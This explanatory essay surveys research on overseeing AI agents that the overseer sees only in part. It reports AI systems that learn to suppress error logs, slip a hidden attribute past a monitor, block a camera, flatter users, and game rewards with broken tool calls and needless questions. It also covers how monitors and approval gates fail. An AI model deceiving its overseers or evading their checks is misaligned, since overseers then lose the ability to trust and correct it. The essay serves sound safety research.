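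### The boundary as a hidden component

An overseer who relies on a limit usually can't see whether it works. A credential named "staging-cleanup" may also have rights on the live database. In Dhuri's experiment, a setup mistake left four AI companies' access keys where every agent could read them. No agent used another company's key, but the actual limits on the agents differed from the ones the designer had planned. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated with one another. Rashidi writes that sandboxes inherit flaws from the software they are built on, and that none of the enforcement methods in the survey deals with mistakes by the person who writes the policy.

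An overseer can test whether the limits hold. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that forbidden operations failed, that permitted ones still worked and that several ways around the limits were blocked. If a required check failed, they discarded the run and started again in a new sandbox. For clean.sh, the company could put a dummy order in the live database, try to delete it with the agent's credential and confirm that the deletion fails. It should repeat the test whenever someone changes the credential's permissions. It could also set an alarm for any change the agent's account makes to live data.

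This is easier than predicting what each new script will do, because a boundary usually changes less often than the commands that run inside it. But a test covers only the routes someone thought to try. The dummy order would not reveal a second credential in a forgotten file, or a scheduled job that copies test data into the live system. An alarm might detect the resulting damage, but possibly too late to prevent it.

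### Work that needs dangerous reach

For many tasks, any limit that ruled out every harmful effect would also stop the agent from doing the task. An agent that corrects customers' addresses has to be able to change them, so it can also enter a wrong one. An agent that pays invoices can pay the wrong supplier.

Limits can still make the overseer's decision easier. If the agent can change only one customer's address, the overseer has to check one address instead of the whole database. Like good backups, a spending limit reduces the possible loss, so the overseer can accept a higher chance of error. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an agent limited to €200 per payment could still lose €20,000 over a hundred payments.

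## What does an AI learn from approvals given on a partial view?

An overseer's answer allows or refuses an action, but companies also use such answers to train their models. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept and reject.

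Training an AI on approvals is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Here the reward is the approval, which depends on what the overseer can see. Two actions that look the same to the overseer earn the same reward even if one of them does harm, and an action that looks better earns more even if it is worse.

Suppose an agent can tidy the test data either with a long command that spells out every deletion or with "clean.sh staging", which shows none of them. If overseers hesitate over the long command and approve the short one, training will make the short one more common, even if nobody intends to hide anything. As training continues, actions that look safe to the overseer can therefore become more likely to cause harm.

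### What the evaluator believes

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what such training favours. In its model, the agent sees everything relevant, but the *evaluator*, the person whose feedback trains it, sees only part. The evaluator's *belief* is the probability they give to each history of events that could explain what they saw. They prefer the view with the higher average value under this belief, with some random error.

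Let *G(h)* be the true value of a history *h*, *v(h)* what the evaluator sees of it, and *B(h′ | v(h))* the probability the evaluator gives to a possible history *h′* after seeing that view. The apparent value of *h* is the sum of *B(h′ | v(h)) G(h′)* over every possible *h′*. With unlimited feedback, standard training selects the behaviour with the highest average apparent value.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, compared with the behaviour that is truly best:

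- *Deceptive inflation*: the agent's work looks better, and the evaluator overestimates it by more on average.
- *Overjustification*: the agent's work is worse, but the evaluator underestimates it by less on average, because the agent has spent effort on making a good impression.

Suppose the overseer always sees the same view of a given history, and training selects behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Then the overseer must, on average, overestimate the selected behaviour more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. This is because the gap between apparent and true value is larger for the selected behaviour, and that gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate.

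The theorem assumes that the evaluator's belief stays the same while the agent changes. It applies even if the agent does not intend to deceive. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would make no error on average, even without seeing anything, but Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic.

### An installation with hidden errors

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics cards. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, and successfully installing CUDA adds another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 if the log shows the failure and 6 if the agent has suppressed the error message.

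Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. If only the drivers appear in the log, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of −5. The average is −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
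| Tries CUDA and leaves errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to suppress errors. This changes once the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, because a silent log then looks worse than a visible error.

But too much suspicion causes overjustification, where the agent chooses a worse action to show that it isn't hiding anything. If CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value stopping at −4.4 and a visible attempt at its true value of −2.5, so training favours attempting an installation that will probably fail.

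Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted. These toy experiments test the calculation, not how real people or language models behave.

### When feedback reveals the true values

Part of the problem is that standard training assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues found that even with unlimited feedback, a training program that knew what the evaluator saw and believed could work out the true values only if no other possible set of values would produce the same feedback. Sets that differ only by a constant added to every value count as the same, because they lead to the same best behaviour.

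The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the feedback depends only on the average of their values, which is 11. The true value is 11 in both cases, but values of 111 with suppression and −89 without it would produce the same feedback. A program that inferred those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even if it had an exact model of the evaluator's beliefs.

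In a second example, the agent can install the NumPy package quietly or with a long report that the user doesn't want. A silent log could mean that the agent succeeded quietly or that it didn't try. Here the program can recover the true values, because it can learn the value of not trying from other logs and then work out the value of a quiet success.

In four simulated cases from these two examples, standard training always produced the wrong behaviour. Modelling the evaluator's belief corrected it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those corrections to luck.

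The program also needs the right model of that belief. When the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a small error in the model causes only a small error in the recovered values. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter, or combining feedback on partial views, which is easy to collect, with some feedback on full views, which is harder to collect.

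An overseer could also ask the AI what happened, but someone has to reward its answers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if a fallible evaluator's errors follow a pattern the agent can learn, a sufficiently capable agent will generalise in an undesirable way. For example, an agent asked whether some code is correct may learn to give the answer the evaluator would believe.

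### MONA: rewarding a forecast

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses harmful plans that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early step credit for rewards that arrive later, so it can strengthen a plan that nobody understood. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each step for its immediate result plus an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be, without counting later outcomes.

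Ordinary training teaches an agent in state *s* to choose the action *a* that maximises the immediate reward *r(s, a)* plus the expected later rewards. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's forecast, *f(s, a)*, so the agent maximises *r(s, a)* + *f(s, a)*. Farquhar and colleagues proved that, in their model, this removes any incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the forecast, for example by making a bad step sound promising.

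They tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two tasks with two steps each:

- **Programming.** The model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. Ordinary training led to tests that were correct but too easy, and to code that passed them but did badly on better tests kept aside. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.
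- **Loans.** The model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without nationality.

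Both methods used the same rewards for each step in every task, so the difference in results came from whether a step received credit for later rewards. In the third experiment, a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for extra reward, but the MONA agent didn't.

The protection disappeared when the forecast depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with the result of passing the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker. The model again learned to convey nationality because this improved the result.

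MONA therefore depends on how well the overseer foresees an action's consequences. Suppose an overseer doesn't know about the nightly job and forecasts that emptying the test database is harmless. MONA rewards that step, and the ruined reference dataset the next morning doesn't reduce the reward. Ordinary training could correct the mistake if its reward included the dataset's condition. An overseer could consult better forecasters, but they may predict a good result for the wrong reason. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without saying why.

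MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers, so designers have to keep steps small enough to judge. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top Go players first took for a blunder. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. Their experiments are good evidence for how the method works, but weak evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

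### When an AI with the same goal gains by not asking

The failures so far come from rewarding the wrong thing, but a partial view causes problems even when the AI and the person have the same goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an AI that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. If the person knows everything the AI knows and chooses rationally, the AI never does better by bypassing them.

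*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

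| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks before running code, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average payoff across the four combinations of code and version is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the person can infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

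The AI can't describe the code, so it does better here by not asking. If it could send the word "legacy" or "modern" with each request, it could always ask, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an AI that can report everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational person.

An AI may ask for approval less often when the person knows more but still not everything. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best strategy is for the AI to run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the person makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the AI send more messages, but still too few to report everything, can have the same effect on how often it asks.

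These theorems don't justify letting real agents skip an approval gate. They assume that the AI and the person value outcomes identically, that asking doesn't lower the payoff, and that there is only one decision. Companies use gates partly because they can't be sure an agent's goals match theirs. Even in the example, the strategy worth 7/4 sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1. If that loss were a harm, the strategy would not count as sound.

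### When a helpful AI hides information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the AI and the person share a goal, and examines whether the AI would ever reduce what the person can see. It counts an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and given the person more information.

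An AI that shares the person's goal would often reveal its errors. In one example, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the AI can first turn on a log that reports failures. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without the log, the person's best choice is not to run it, for a value of 0. With the log, the person runs it only when CUDA works, for an average value of 0.5. The AI therefore turns on the log, whereas the agent trained on approval in the earlier CUDA example learned to suppress errors.

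But Emmons and colleagues found three reasons for such an AI to interfere:

- **To pass on what it knows.** A person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the AI knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If it can't explain, it does best by removing the incompatible ones from the list.
- **To learn what the person prefers.** The AI can make two similar computers look different and see which one the person picks.
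- **To prevent mistakes.** A summary says which of two options is better, while the full manual also says by how much. If people make more mistakes when the difference is small, the summary can lead to better choices. With the paper's numbers, the average value is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

The first reason no longer applies if the AI can tell the person what it knows without any time or effort, and the second no longer applies if the person can also tell the AI what they want. Emmons and colleagues note that real communication takes time and that people and AIs may misunderstand each other. Even a well-meant filter creates a hidden component for an overseer, because someone who sees the shortened list can't check whether the AI was right about compatibility.

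### A monitor that reads the whole record

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a remedy for deception on small language models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The agent earns a reward based on the final outcome. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of what the agent did and points out any deception. A fixed verifier checks the monitor's claims, and confirmed claims reduce the agent's reward. The agent and monitor train together, so the monitor can adapt as the agent changes.

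Li and colleagues proved that, with a perfect verifier and penalties larger than the gains from deception, the agent's best strategy is to be honest. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough and the remaining penalty is large enough.

In experiments, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It also increased the rate of tasks completed without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a simulated shop. The improvement persisted when the monitor was less capable than the agent. This is evidence that giving the evaluator more of the record improves what a model learns. But the record covers only the agent's actions and observations, so it may not mention a nightly job that runs later.

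### Products trained on user reactions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said the changes weakened its main reward signal, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

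This shows that approval can teach a deployed model the wrong thing, but it isn't a clear example of approval given on a partial view. Users could read the whole reply but couldn't see how following the advice would turn out, and some may simply have liked the flattery.

Cursor's experience with Composer, its coding agent, is closer to the theory. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* describes two ways Composer learned to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding broken tool calls from the training data, so Composer could escape a penalty by producing one. Cursor then began counting broken calls as failures. Composer also asked unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the drop in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

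The first problem came from a gap in the data available to the training program, and the second from a reward that made doing nothing look safe. Cursor argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each attempt to fool them works like a bug report. That is plausible for faults people notice. In a comparison summarised by daily.dev, users kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often after this training and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But those figures also measure user reactions, so they can't reveal harm that users missed. A developer will probably complain about an edit that immediately breaks the program. But a developer who approved clean.sh may never connect it with a dataset that another team found damaged the next morning, and the training data will still record an approval.
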